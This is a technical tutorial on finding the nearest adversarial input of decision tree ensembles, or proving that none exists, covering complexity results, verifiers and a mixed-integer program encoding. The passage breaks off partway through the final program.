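# Finding the nearest adversarial input of a decision tree ensemble, or proving there is none

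## What is the nearest adversarial input of a tree ensemble, and what would prove that none is near?

A decision tree classifies an input through a series of comparisons. Each internal node compares one feature with a threshold. The input goes left if its value for that feature is at most the threshold and right otherwise, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. A single tree tends to fit its training data too closely, so practitioners usually combine many trees into a tree ensemble, which classifies by adding the trees' outputs or taking a vote. The two main kinds are random forests and gradient boosted decision trees (GBDTs).

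Tree ensembles are especially common for tabular data (data in rows and columns), such as loan applications or medical records. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) calls them the preferred choice for such data and cites studies in which they outperform deep neural networks.

Tree ensembles can also be brittle. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, trained boosted trees and a random forest to tell handwritten 2s from handwritten 6s. Both models got at most 0.25% of the test images wrong, yet both switched class after negligible changes to the pixels. Test accuracy does not reveal this brittleness because it is measured only on the unmodified test images. To detect it, one has to measure how far an input must move before the model's prediction changes. A search that tries many small changes and finds none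 that works may have missed one. Formal methods, which use logic and mathematics to establish guarantees about software, can prove that no change within a given distance alters the prediction.

### Splits, leaf boxes and the ensemble score

Every split compares one feature with one number, so the inputs that reach a given leaf fill a box with sides parallel to the axes. This is the leaf box. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, compute the boxes from the root downwards. The root's box is the whole input space. A split on feature $t$ at threshold $\eta$ cuts that box along one feature only: the left child keeps the part with $x_t \le \eta$, the right child keeps the part with $x_t > \eta$, and the intervals for all other features stay as they were. One pass through the tree yields the box of every leaf. Each side is an interval $(l, r]$, which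 excludes its lower end and includes its upper end. (Some papers send $x_t = \eta$ to the right instead, which swaps the open and closed ends.)

The boxes of one tree cover the space without overlapping, but boxes from different trees do overlap. If we pick one leaf from each tree and their boxes share at least one point, the leaves form a leaf combination, and the region they share is also a box. Each tree gives the same output everywhere in that region, so the ensemble does too. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) calls this a valid tuple, and *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) calls it an output configuration. With $K$ trees of $N$ leaves each, there are $N^K$ ways to pick one leaf per tree. In many of these picks the boxes share no point, but enough valid combinations can remain that finding the nearest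 input of another class is NP-complete in general.

Random forests and GBDTs differ mostly in training. A random forest trains its trees independently, each on a random part of the data. Gradient boosting trains them in sequence, each new tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019) point out in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* that both trained models add up the outputs of their trees, and that for a verifier they differ only in what happens to the sum. A forest divides it by the number of trees, while a boosted model leaves it unchanged or transforms it into probabilities. However, boosted models tend to have more trees than forests, and their trees tend to be shallower, typically 2 to 10 levels deep.

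The ensemble score is that sum,

$$F(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x),$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the value of the leaf that $x$ reaches in tree $k$. With two classes, a score above 0 means positive. A forest that counts votes fits this form if each tree contributes +1 or −1. The original random forest did count votes, whereas the version that scikit-learn's *Ensemble methods* describes, from the user guide of a popular Python library, averages the class probabilities of the trees. That fits as well: subtract one half from each tree's probability, and the sum is positive exactly when the average exceeds one half. For boosted models scikit-learn adds a constant base value and then passes the total through a function that depends on the training loss. The constant behaves like a tree with a single leaf. In ordinary two-class boosting the function turns a total of 0 into a probability of one half and rises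 steadily, so it leaves the class boundary where it was.

The two-class case extends easily to boosted models with more classes, which have one group of trees per class and predict the class with the highest total. To check whether a rival class's total can exceed the current one's, Chen and colleagues merge the two groups, flip the signs of the leaf values in one of them, and treat the result as a two-class ensemble with twice as many trees as one group. The smallest distance over all rivals is the distance to the nearest input that changes the prediction.

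### An example with three trees

Take an ensemble with two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and these three trees.

| Tree | Leaves |
|---|---|
| A | −3 if $x_1 \le 3$; +2 if $x_1 > 3$ and $x_2 \le 4$; −1 if $x_1 > 3$ and $x_2 > 4$ |
| B | −1 if $x_2 \le 4$; +2 if $4 < x_2 \le 5$; +4 if $x_2 > 5$ |
| C | −2 if $x_1 \le 5$; +1 if $x_1 > 5$ |

The thresholds on $x_1$ (3 and 5) and $x_2$ (4 and 5) divide the plane into nine cells. Each entry below adds the leaf values in the order A, B, C.

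| | $x_1 \le 3$ | $3 < x_1 \le 5$ | $x_1 > 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2 > 5$ | −3 + 4 − 2 = **−1** | −1 + 4 − 2 = **+1** | −1 + 4 + 1 = **+4** |
| $4 < x_2 \le 5$ | −3 + 2 − 2 = **−3** | −1 + 2 − 2 = **−1** | −1 + 2 + 1 = **+2** |
| $x_2 \le 4$ | −3 − 1 − 2 = **−6** | 2 − 1 − 2 = **−1** | 2 − 1 + 1 = **+2** |

There are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 ways to pick one leaf from each tree, but only nine are leaf combinations, one per cell. For example, the −3 leaf of tree A and the +1 leaf of tree C never occur together, since no input has $x_1$ both at most 3 and above 5. The highest leaves of the three trees add up to 2 + 4 + 1 = 7, but no input scores 7, because tree A gives +2 only when $x_2$ is at most 4 and tree B gives +4 only when $x_2$ is above 5. Such conflicts cause much of the difficulty of verification. A method that ignores them can report adversarial inputs that do not exist, but tracking them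 all may mean checking far too many combinations.

We study the input $x = (2, 2.5)$, which lies in the bottom left cell. It scores −6, so the model puts it in the negative class. Four cells have a positive score: the three with $x_1$ above 5 and the top cell of the middle column.

### Measuring the distance

Let $c(x)$ be the class that the model gives to $x$, and let $d$ be some measure of distance between inputs. The minimal adversarial distance of $x$ is

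$$r^* = \min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x') \neq c(x),$$

and an $x'$ at that distance is the nearest adversarial input. The definition compares the model with itself. The true class of $x'$ plays no part in it, though Chen and colleagues do assume that the model classifies $x$ correctly to begin with.

Kantchelian and colleagues treat $d$ as the effort an attacker needs to alter an input, for example when a spammer edits a message. The same quantity also describes tolerance to measurement noise, where there is no attacker. They use four distances, which favour different kinds of change.

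| Distance | What it counts | Changes it favours |
|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | number of features that differ | few features, each by any amount |
| $L_1$ | sum of the absolute differences | few features, and by small amounts |
| $L_2$ | square root of the sum of squared differences | small changes, less concentrated |
| $L_\infty$ | largest single difference | many features, each by as little as possible |

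The choice of norm also depends on the data. If every feature is 0 or 1, minimizing $L_1$ or $L_2$ is the same as minimizing $L_0$, and $L_\infty$ is useless because every change has size 1. If some features are harder to change than others, $L_0$ can weight each feature separately.

The score is constant within each cell, so it suffices to measure the distance from $x$ to each cell of the opposite class. If $x_t$ lies in the cell's interval $(l_t, r_t]$, the gap for feature $t$ is 0. If $x_t$ lies above the interval, the gap is $x_t - r_t$, and if it lies below, the gap is $l_t - x_t$. Combining the gaps under the chosen distance measure gives the distance to the cell, and $r^*$ is the smallest such distance over all cells of the opposite class. For $x = (2, 2.5)$, the results for the four positive cells are as follows:

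| Positive cell | Gaps in $x_1$, $x_2$ | $L_0$ | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 < x_1 \le 5$, $x_2 > 5$ | 1, 2.5 | 2 | 3.5 | **2.69** | **2.5** |
| $x_1 > 5$, $x_2 \le 4$ | 3, 0 | **1** | **3** | 3 | 3 |
| $x_1 > 5$, $4 < x_2 \le 5$ | 3, 1.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 3.35 | 3 |
| $x_1 > 5$, $x_2 > 5$ | 3, 2.5 | 2 | 5.5 | 3.91 | 3 |

So $r^*$ is 2.5 under $L_\infty$ and about 2.69 under $L_2$, in both cases by moving both features into the top middle cell. It is 3 under $L_1$ and 1 under $L_0$, in both cases by moving $x_1$ alone past 5. The nearest adversarial input therefore depends on the choice of distance, and a guarantee under one distance may not hold for the same radius under another.

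The point (3, 5) lies exactly 2.5 from $x$ under $L_\infty$, but it scores −3 because the positive cell contains only points with a first feature above 3 and a second above 5. The point (3.001, 5.001) scores +1, at distance 2.501. Adversarial points can get arbitrarily close to distance 2.5 without reaching it, so $r^*$ here is, strictly speaking, an infimum rather than a minimum. The same holds for the $L_1$ and $L_2$ values. The $L_0$ value is attained, since (5.001, 2.5) differs from $x$ in exactly one feature. The other minimum distances would also be attained if the nearest cell were on the lower side of $x$, because cells include their upper ends. In practice, programs cross the threshold by a tiny margin. Kantchelian and colleagues use 0.0001, which is about the numerical tolerance of their solver.

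### Asking about one radius at a time

Many verifiers answer the fixed-radius question rather than compute $r^*$ directly. Given a radius $\varepsilon$, they decide whether there is an input $x'$ with $d(x, x') \le \varepsilon$ and $c(x') \neq c(x)$. Under $L_\infty$, the inputs within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ form a box, which in two dimensions is a square with sides of length $2\varepsilon$. This suits tree ensembles because all their regions are also boxes.

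For an input in the negative class, the question is equivalent to finding the highest ensemble score within the radius, which is how Devos and colleagues state it. If that score is not above 0, no adversarial input exists there. An *upper* bound on the score that is below 0 also proves the region safe, which makes the radius a *lower* bound on $r^*$.

Binary search can narrow down $r^*$ using answers at single radii. A larger region contains every smaller one, so as $\varepsilon$ grows, the true answer switches from no to yes only once. The search can start from any adversarial input. In the example, (6, 2.5) scores +2 and lies at $L_\infty$ distance 4, so $r^*$ is between 0 and 4.

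| Radius tried | Highest score within it | Adversarial input? | Range left for $r^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | no | 2 to 4 |
| 3 | +1 | yes | 2 to 3 |
| 2.5 | −1 | no | 2.5 to 3 |
| 2.75 | +1 | yes | 2.5 to 2.75 |

Each step halves the range, and after ten steps it is about 0.004 wide. Chen and colleagues use ten steps in all their experiments. They scale each feature to run from 0 to 1, and a ten-step search over that whole interval would end with a range about 0.001 wide. This is too coarse for one of their models, a spam classifier for web pages, whose average $r^*$ is only 0.00076. A search there has to start from a narrower range or take more steps.

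### Attacks give upper bounds, verifiers give lower bounds

An attack is an algorithm that looks for adversarial inputs. Anyone can check an input it finds by running the model on it, and the distance from $x$ to any adversarial input is an upper bound on $r^*$. But an attack cannot show that nothing closer exists. Suppose an attack on the example starts from (6, 2.5) and moves the point towards $x$. It can lower $x_1$ to just above 5, at an $L_\infty$ distance of just above 3. Lowering $x_1$ further restores the negative class, and raising $x_2$ slightly doesn't reduce the distance, because the gap in $x_1$ still determines it. An attack that accepts only small steps that reduce the distance stops there and reports 3, when the right value is 2.5. To find a closer adversarial input, it would have to raise $x_2$ past 5 before lowering $x_1$ further.

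Attacks can overestimate the distance by much more on real models. Zhang and colleagues compared four attacks with the exact $L_\infty$ distance, computed by a solver, on a GBDT with 200 trees per class for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their own attack, which works on leaf combinations, ended at about 2.07 times the exact distance. Cube, which makes random changes, ended at 4 times. HSJA and SignOPT, which use only the class the model outputs, ended at 8.36 and 13.93 times, so someone relying on SignOPT alone would overestimate the model's robustness by a factor of about 14.

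A verifier instead tries to prove that no adversarial input lies within some radius, and each such proof gives a lower bound on $r^*$. An exact verifier finds $r^*$ itself. Two properties matter most here, and *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) treats the first as a requirement for any formal method.

A verifier is *sound* if it never declares an input robust when it is not. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always answers yes or no and never "unknown". A verifier that is sound but not complete is easy to build. For example, a crude verifier can add up the highest leaf value each tree can reach within the radius, without checking whether any single input reaches all of those leaves. This verifier is sound because the region is safe whenever the sum is below 0. For the example at radius 2, however, the sum is 2 + 2 − 2 = +2, so the verifier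 has to answer "unknown", although the highest score of any input in the region is −1. Urban and Miné call it a false alarm when a tool reports a correct program as incorrect, and a user who read this "unknown" as evidence of an adversarial input would be making the same mistake.

With an incomplete verifier, binary search still gives a lower bound on $r^*$, because it raises the lower end of its range only to radii the verifier has proved safe. The upper end is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound, because the search must shrink the radius after an "unknown" as well as after a "yes".

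Urban and Miné note that complete verifiers for neural networks typically prove their results for exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds, so the proofs may not hold for it. Rounding affects fewer steps in a tree ensemble, because comparing a feature with a stored threshold involves no calculation, but the sum of several hundred leaf values can still round to the wrong side of 0 if it is close enough to 0.

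Complete methods can take very long, so it is useful for an algorithm to be *anytime*, meaning that it can stop early and still return a valid bound, which improves the longer it runs. Chen et al. and Devos et al. both built anytime verifiers.

Running all three kinds of method on the same model shows how much uncertainty each leaves about the distance to the nearest adversarial input. Chen and colleagues ran an attack, an exact solver and their incomplete verifier on GBDTs with standard training. The figures below are average $L_\infty$ distances over 500 inputs per dataset, with features scaled from 0 to 1.

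| Dataset | Lower bound (verifier) | Exact $r^*$ | Upper bound (attack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.208 | 0.210 | 0.221 |
| diabetes | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.064 |
| ijcnn1 | 0.026 | 0.030 | 0.047 |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.152 |
| webspam | 0.0005 | 0.00076 | 0.027 |

On breast-cancer, the attack's distance is nearly equal to the verifier's lower bound, so the exact solver adds little. On webspam, the attack's distance is 54 times the bound. Almost all of that gap comes from the attack, whose average distance is about 35 times the exact one, while the bound is two thirds of the exact value. These results cover one attack on a handful of models, and a stronger attack would narrow the gap. Still, identifying the models on which the attack was failing required a lower bound or an exact value.

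The average $r^*$ is a poor guide to how many inputs are safe at a given distance, so papers also report *verified accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust at a stated radius. Chen and colleagues report a verified accuracy of 78% for a 200-tree GBDT they trained on MNIST to resist adversarial changes. Their $L_\infty$ radius of 0.2 lets every pixel change at once by up to a fifth of the range from black to white. The other 22% includes images that the model misclassifies, images that have an adversarial input within 0.2, and images that the verifier could not decide. The true share of robust, correctly classified images is therefore at least 78%, and an attack on the remaining images would show how much higher it could be.

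## How hard is it to find the nearest adversarial input?

For a single tree, the problem is easy because the cells are the tree's leaf boxes. Chen and colleagues measure the gaps between $x$ and every leaf box of another class and take the smallest distance. With $n$ leaves and $d$ features, this takes $O(nd)$ time, or time at most proportional to $n \times d$, because each of the $n$ boxes has $d$ intervals to compare with $x$. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) note in *On $\ell_p$-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* that the method works for any of the usual distances, because only the step that turns the gaps into one number depends on the distance.

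Most of that work is repetition, because a split changes only one interval of a box. Chen and colleagues therefore also give an $O(n)$ version for $L_\infty$, which measures the distance on the way down the tree. It carries along the current box and its distance from $x$. At each branch only one gap can have grown, so the new distance is the larger of the old distance and that gap. At a leaf of another class, the algorithm compares the distance with the smallest one found so far. (The published pseudocode starts this smallest distance at 0, and then the answer is always 0. It has to start at infinity.)

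Here is the $O(n)$ version on tree A of the example, for $x = (2, 2.5)$:

| Box reached | $L_\infty$ distance from $x$ | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| whole space | 0 | split on $x_1$ at 3 |
| $x_1 \le 3$ | 0 | leaf −3, same class, ignore |
| $x_1 > 3$ | 1 | split on $x_2$ at 4 |
| $x_1 > 3$, $x_2 \le 4$ | 1 | leaf +2, other class, smallest distance is now 1 |
| $x_1 > 3$, $x_2 > 4$ | 1.5 | leaf −1, same class, ignore |

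So tree A alone has $r^* = 1$, while the three trees together have $r^* = 2.5$. Running the algorithm on each tree separately does not give the ensemble's distance. If the top leaf of tree B were worth +3 instead of +4, the top middle cell would score 0 and the ensemble's $r^*$ would rise to 3, but the single-tree distances would not change.

One can, however, merge the trees into a single tree. In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) merge forests whose trees vote by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. The same method works for scores if each final leaf holds the sum of the leaf values along its path. Trees A, B and C become one tree with 18 leaves, nine of which no input can reach, and the single-tree algorithm then finds $r^*$. But merging 100 trees of 8 leaves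 each would give a tree with $8^{100}$ leaves, or about $10^{90}$.

### Why there is probably no shortcut

Kantchelian and colleagues show that a fast general method is very unlikely, because tree ensembles can encode 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem consists of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or", and asks whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true at once. Take these three clauses:

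- $a$ or not $b$ or $c$
- not $a$ or $b$ or $c$
- not $a$ or not $b$ or not $c$

The encoding has one feature per variable, and a value above 0.5 stands for "true". Each clause becomes one tree, which checks the clause's variables one after another. The tree for the first clause starts with $a$. If $a$ is true, the clause is true, and the input reaches a leaf worth +1. Otherwise the tree checks $b$, and the input reaches a +1 leaf if $b$ is false. If $b$ is true, the tree checks $c$, and the input reaches a +1 leaf if $c$ is true. The clause is false only if $a$ is false, $b$ is true and $c$ is false, and that path ends in a leaf worth minus the number of clauses, here −3.

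With $m$ clauses, an input that makes all of them true scores $m$. If a clause is false, its tree contributes $-m$ and the other trees together contribute at most $m - 1$, so the score is at most $-1$. In the example, setting all three variables to false scores $+3$, while changing $b$ to true makes the first clause false and gives $-3 + 1 + 1 = -1$. The ensemble therefore has an input with a positive score exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

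Merely deciding whether *any* input gets a positive score is therefore NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly, in this case an input with a positive score. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in NP, because a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Nobody has found such a method, and most researchers believe none exists.

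The search is hard under every distance measure because the argument doesn't depend on distance. We can pick any assignment of true and false and run the ensemble on the matching input. If the score is positive, the assignment solves the 3-SAT problem. If it is negative, a method that returns the nearest adversarial input, or reports that there is none, would tell us whether a solution exists. Exact verification is also NP-complete for ReLU neural networks.

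Proving that there is no adversarial input is harder than proving that there is one, because no single input can serve as the proof. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies the closely related question of whether the prediction can change when some features keep their values and the rest may take any value. Deciding that it cannot change is coNP-complete. If NP and coNP differ, as most researchers believe, then no proof format offers short proofs for all such cases.

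The problem stays hard even when the trees are small, since the trees in Kantchelian and colleagues' construction have only four leaves. But their construction relies on one leaf outweighing all the other trees, which cannot happen in a forest where every tree has one vote. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that the problem is also hard for these forests, using trees that test at most two features. They start from another NP-complete problem, which is to decide whether a network contains $k$ points that all have direct links to each other. Each point becomes a yes/no feature and gets one tree, which votes "positive" if the point is selected. Each unlinked pair gets as many trees as there are points, and these vote "negative" if both points of the pair are selected. Selecting one unlinked pair therefore loses at least as many votes as all the selected points can gain. The forest also includes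 enough trees that always vote "negative" to ensure that a positive majority needs $k$ selected points with every pair linked.

### Few trees or few features

NP-completeness describes how the time grows when everything about the model may grow. Chen and colleagues give a more precise bound for $K$ trees with at most $n$ leaves each and $d$ features. Exact verification takes

$$\min\{\,O(n^K),\; O((2Kn)^d)\,\}$$

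time. The $n^K$ bound counts the ways to pick one leaf per tree. Chen and colleagues derive the $(2Kn)^d$ bound from a graph that links overlapping leaf boxes, but the grid of cells in the example shows roughly where it comes from. The trees have at most $K(n-1)$ thresholds in total, which cut each feature into at most $Kn$ intervals and the space into at most $(Kn)^d$ cells. A verifier could check them all.

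If the number of trees is fixed, $n^K$ is polynomial in the size of the trees, and if the number of features is fixed, $(2Kn)^d$ is polynomial in the size of the whole ensemble. But these bounds are small enough to be practical only when there are very few trees or very few features. For 100 trees of 256 leaves, $(2Kn)^d$ is about 2.6 billion with two features, which a computer can manage, and about $10^{94}$ with twenty.

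A better algorithm probably can't remove $K$ from the exponent. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that the $L_0$ version, where the task is to change as few features as possible, is W[1]-hard in the number of trees for voting forests with yes/no features. This is strong evidence against any algorithm whose running time is a fixed power of the model's size multiplied by a factor that depends only on $K$. Bassan and colleagues extend the analysis to weighted votes, which cover boosted trees. They conclude that a few deep trees are computationally preferable to many shallow ones. For example, the $n^K$ bound gives $10^{20}$ combinations for 10 trees of 100 leaves and $10^{100}$ for 100 trees of 10 leaves, though both ensembles have 1,000 leaves in total.

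With yes/no features, limiting the number of changes also helps. One can flip every set of up to $k$ features in turn and run the model each time, however many trees it has. For images of 784 black-or-white pixels, checking every change of up to three pixels takes about 80 million runs, and each further pixel multiplies that number by up to several hundred. The number of runs grows roughly as the number of features to the power $k$, and Ordyniak and colleagues show that this exponent is also unlikely to be avoidable.

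Restricting the ensemble can also make the problem tractable. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) describes a class of ensembles that a verifier can check in polynomial time.

### Trees with a single split

The distance measure does affect the difficulty when every tree is a decision stump, a tree with one split and two leaves. Each stump tests one feature, so the ensemble's score is a sum of separate functions, one per feature. Finding the nearest adversarial input then means choosing which features to change and by how much.

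Suppose an input scores −8 and three features can raise the score:

| Feature | Distance to the threshold | Rise in score from crossing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 |

Under $L_\infty$, each feature can move by up to $\varepsilon$ regardless of the others, so the verifier can find the best value for each feature separately and add up the results. Just past radius 4, features 1 and 2 both cross their thresholds and the score becomes +1, so $r^* = 4$. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) shows that this exact check takes $O(T \log T)$ time for $T$ stumps, mostly to sort the thresholds.

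Under $L_0$, distance is the number of changed features, so it is best to change the features that can raise the score most. Changing feature 3 alone brings the score to −1, and changing features 2 and 3 together brings it to +4, so $r^* = 2$. Wang and colleagues do this in $O(T + d \log d)$ time.

Under $L_1$, the changes to all features count toward one shared budget. With a budget of 7.5, changing features 1 and 2 uses just over 7 and brings the score to +1. Feature 3 raises the score most, both in total and per unit of distance, but changing it leaves only 2.5, too little for either of the others, and the score stops at −1. Choosing the best set of features under a shared budget is the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit. The yes/no version of this problem is NP-complete.

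Wang and colleagues use this resemblance to prove hardness for every $L_p$ distance with $0 < p < \infty$, including $L_1$ and $L_2$. These distances measure a change $\delta$ by $(\sum_t |\delta_t|^p)^{1/p}$. An item of weight $w$ and value $v$ becomes a stump whose threshold lies $w^{1/p}$ away from the input, and crossing that threshold moves the score by $v$ towards the other class. A weight limit $C$ becomes the radius $C^{1/p}$. A change can then cross a set of thresholds and stay within the radius when the matching items fit in the bag. The published proof is imprecise about cases that fall exactly on a boundary, but if the weights and values are whole numbers, shifting the weight limit and the target value by half a unit fixes this.

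So for stumps, exact verification takes polynomial time under $L_0$ and $L_\infty$ and is NP-complete for the distances in between. This advantage disappears once trees can have two splits. Ordyniak and colleagues show that for such trees it is NP-hard even to decide whether any input gets the other class.

### What this means for trained models

Even the NP-complete cases can be solved quickly in practice. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, an exact solver under $L_1$ took 0.017 to 0.11 seconds per input on trained ensembles of 20 stumps. They also built an incomplete verifier that divides the budget into small steps and stays sound by rounding in the attacker's favour. It was roughly 40 to 120 times faster, and its share of unverified test inputs was at most 0.1 percentage points higher.

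An NP-completeness proof requires only that some ensembles be hard, and training may never produce them. Kantchelian and colleagues note that models from common training methods might still be easy to evade. The worst case predicts little about the times that Chen and colleagues measured for an exact solver on normally trained GBDTs. The bound in the table is the smaller of $n^K$ and $(2Kn)^d$, where $n$ is the maximum number of leaves that the trees' depth allows.

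| Dataset | Trees | Depth | Features | Worst-case bound | Average time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 4 | 6 | 10 | $10^{7}$ | 0.012 s |
| diabetes | 20 | 5 | 8 | $10^{25}$ | 0.061 s |
| HIGGS | 300 | 8 | 28 | $10^{145}$ | 68 min |
| webspam | 100 | 8 | 254 | $10^{241}$ | 47 s |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 1,000 | 4 | 784 | $10^{1204}$ | 23 s |

The digit model has by far the largest bound, yet the solver was about 180 times faster on it than on the model for HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset. The models differ in both data and shape, so the table cannot isolate the effect of depth. But it does show that advice based on worst-case bounds, to prefer a few deep trees, need not hold for a particular pair of models.

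A small radius can make even a hard ensemble easy to check, because only leaves whose boxes touch the region around $x$ matter. At $L_\infty$ radius 2, inputs around (2, 2.5) can reach three leaves of tree A, two of tree B and one of tree C, so six of the 18 picks remain. At radius 1, they can reach only one leaf per tree, so running the model once proves the whole region safe. Even when the 3-SAT ensemble encodes a hard problem, no split can change its outcome within an $L_\infty$ radius below 0.5 of an input whose features are all 0.

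Whether a radius is small depends on how dense the thresholds are. The HIGGS model's average $r^*$ is only 0.0028 on features scaled from 0 to 1, but its 300 trees can have up to 76,500 splits, or about 2,700 per feature. If the thresholds were all different and evenly spread, about 15 per feature would lie within 0.0028 of an input, and a verifier would have to account for all their combinations across 28 features.

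Ensemble size affects verification time when the dataset stays the same. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports that verification time for random forests grew exponentially, or as a large power, with both the depth and the number of trees. Depth had no clear effect on Ionosphere, a small dataset. On datasets that were hard to verify, using a tenth of the trees made the procedure between 10 and more than 1,000 times as efficient.

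## How does a mixed-integer program find the exact nearest input?

A large ensemble has too many cells to measure the distance from $x$ to each one. Kantchelian and colleagues instead describe all the cells at once with linear constraints and leave the search to a general-purpose solver. The result is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). The solver minimizes a weighted sum of variables subject to linear equations and inequalities, and some of the variables must be whole numbers. Such programs are NP-hard in general, so the encoding doesn't make the problem any easier in the worst case, but solvers have become very good. Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, cite an estimate that the computation needed to solve the same problems has fallen by a factor of $10^{11}$.

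### Variables for splits and leaves

Every distinct split condition gets a binary variable, which is 1 if the condition holds for the altered input $x'$ and 0 if it doesn't. The three-tree example has five splits but needs only four variables, because trees A and B both compare $x_2$ with 4.

| Variable | Equals 1 if |
|---|---|
| $p_1$ | $x'_1 \le 3$ |
| $p_2$ | $x'_1 \le 5$ |
| $p_3$ | $x'_2 \le 4$ |
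| $p_4$ | $x'_2 \le 5$ |

Every leaf gets a variable between 0 and 1, which should be 1 if $x'$ reaches the leaf and 0 otherwise. Let $a_1, a_2, a_3$ be the variables for the leaves of tree A worth −3, +2 and −1, $b_1, b_2, b_3$ for the leaves of tree B worth −1, +2 and +4, and $c_1, c_2$ for the leaves of tree C worth −2 and +1.

Some settings of the split variables describe no input. A value of at most 3 is also at most 5, so $p_1 = 1$ with $p_2 = 0$ is a contradiction. The constraint $p_1 \le p_2$ excludes it, and $p_3 \le p_4$ does the same for the other feature. In general, a feature with thresholds $\tau_1 < \dots < \tau_K$ needs the $K - 1$ inequalities $p_1 \le p_2 \le \dots \le p_K$. Four binary variables have 16 settings, and the two ordering constraints leave nine of them, one for each cell.

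The next constraints tie the leaves to the splits. An input reaches exactly one leaf per tree, so each tree's leaf variables add up to 1. At the root of a tree, the condition holds exactly when the input ends in a leaf on the left side. For tree A this gives

$$a_1 = p_1 = 1 - (a_2 + a_3).$$

An equation would be wrong at the internal node of tree A, because $x'$ may never get there. If $x'_1 \le 3$, the input stops at the −3 leaf and both $a_2$ and $a_3$ are 0, whatever the value of $x'_2$. The constraint for this node is therefore

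$$a_2 \le p_3 \le 1 - a_3.$$

When the input doesn't reach the node, this becomes $0 \le p_3 \le 1$ and excludes nothing. When the input does reach the node, the inequalities determine the leaf. For example, if $p_1 = 0$ and $p_3 = 1$, the constraints at the root require $a_2 + a_3 = 1$ and those at the internal node require $a_3 \le 0$, so $a_2 = 1$. The same argument works from root to leaf in any tree. Once the split variables are 0 or 1, the leaf variables must be too, so the program doesn't have to declare them as integers. Kantchelian and colleagues leave them continuous so that the solver has fewer variables to branch on.

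The program rules out conflicting leaves by using the same variable $p_3$ in the constraints of both tree A and tree B. If $x'$ reaches the +2 leaf of tree A, then $p_3 = 1$, so $b_1 = 1$ and $b_3 = 0$. The score therefore can't be 7, the sum of the three trees' highest leaves.

One more constraint requires the score to be positive:

$$-3a_1 + 2a_2 - a_3 - b_1 + 2b_2 + 4b_3 - 2c_1 + c_2 \ge 1.$$

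Solvers cannot handle a strict inequality such as "above 0". All leaf values in the example are whole numbers, so "at least 1" is equivalent. For other leaf values, a small positive margin is enough. Kantchelian and colleagues only require the score to be at least 0, which would also allow an input that scores exactly 0 and so stays in the negative class.

### Turning distance into weights

The gap between $x$ and an interval does not depend on the solution, so one can compute all the gaps before the solver starts. Number the intervals of a feature from 0 (lowest) to $K$ (highest), and let $g_k$ be the gap between $x$ and interval $k$. If $x'$ lies in interval $k$, then $p_{k+1}, \dots, p_K$ are 1 and the feature's other split variables are 0. The feature's contribution to the objective is

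$$g_K^{\rho} + \sum_{i=1}^{K} \left(g_{i-1}^{\rho} - g_i^{\rho}\right) p_i,$$

with $\rho = 1$ for $L_1$ and $\rho = 2$ for $L_2$. Everything in this sum cancels except $g_k^{\rho}$. For $L_0$, one replaces $g^\rho$ by 0 if the gap is 0 and by 1 otherwise. For $L_2$, the program minimizes the squared distance, which has its minimum at the same input.

For $x = (2, 2.5)$, the gaps in $x_1$ are 0, 1 and 3, and the gaps in $x_2$ are 0, 1.5 and 2.5. The objective is the sum of the following contributions.

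| Distance | Contribution of $x_1$ | Contribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | $1 - p_1$ | $1 - p_3$ |
| $L_1$ | $3 - p_1 - 2p_2$ | $2.5 - 1.5p_3 - p_4$ |
| $L_2$, squared | $9 - p_1 - 8p_2$ | $6.25 - 2.25p_3 - 4p_4$ |

The $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single feature rather than the sum of the changes, so minimizing it takes one extra continuous variable $b$. The program minimizes $b$ and requires each feature's $L_1$ contribution to be at most $b$.

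The whole program for $L_0$ is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimize}\quad & 2 - p_1 - p_3 \\
\text{subject to}\quad & p_1 \le p_2, \quad p_3 \le p_4 \\
& a_1 + a_2 + a_3 = 1, \quad b_1 + b_2 + b_3 = 1, \quad c_1 + c_2 = 1 \\
& a_1 = p_1 = 1 - (a_2 + a_3), \quad a_2 \le p_3 \le 1 - a_3 \\
& b_1 = p_3 = 1 - (b_2 + b_3), \quad b_2 \le p_4 \le 1 - b_3 \\
& c_1 = p_2 = 1 - c_2 \\
& -3a_1 + 2a_2 - a_3 - b_1 + 2b_2 + 4b_3 - 2c_1 + c_2 \ge 1 \\
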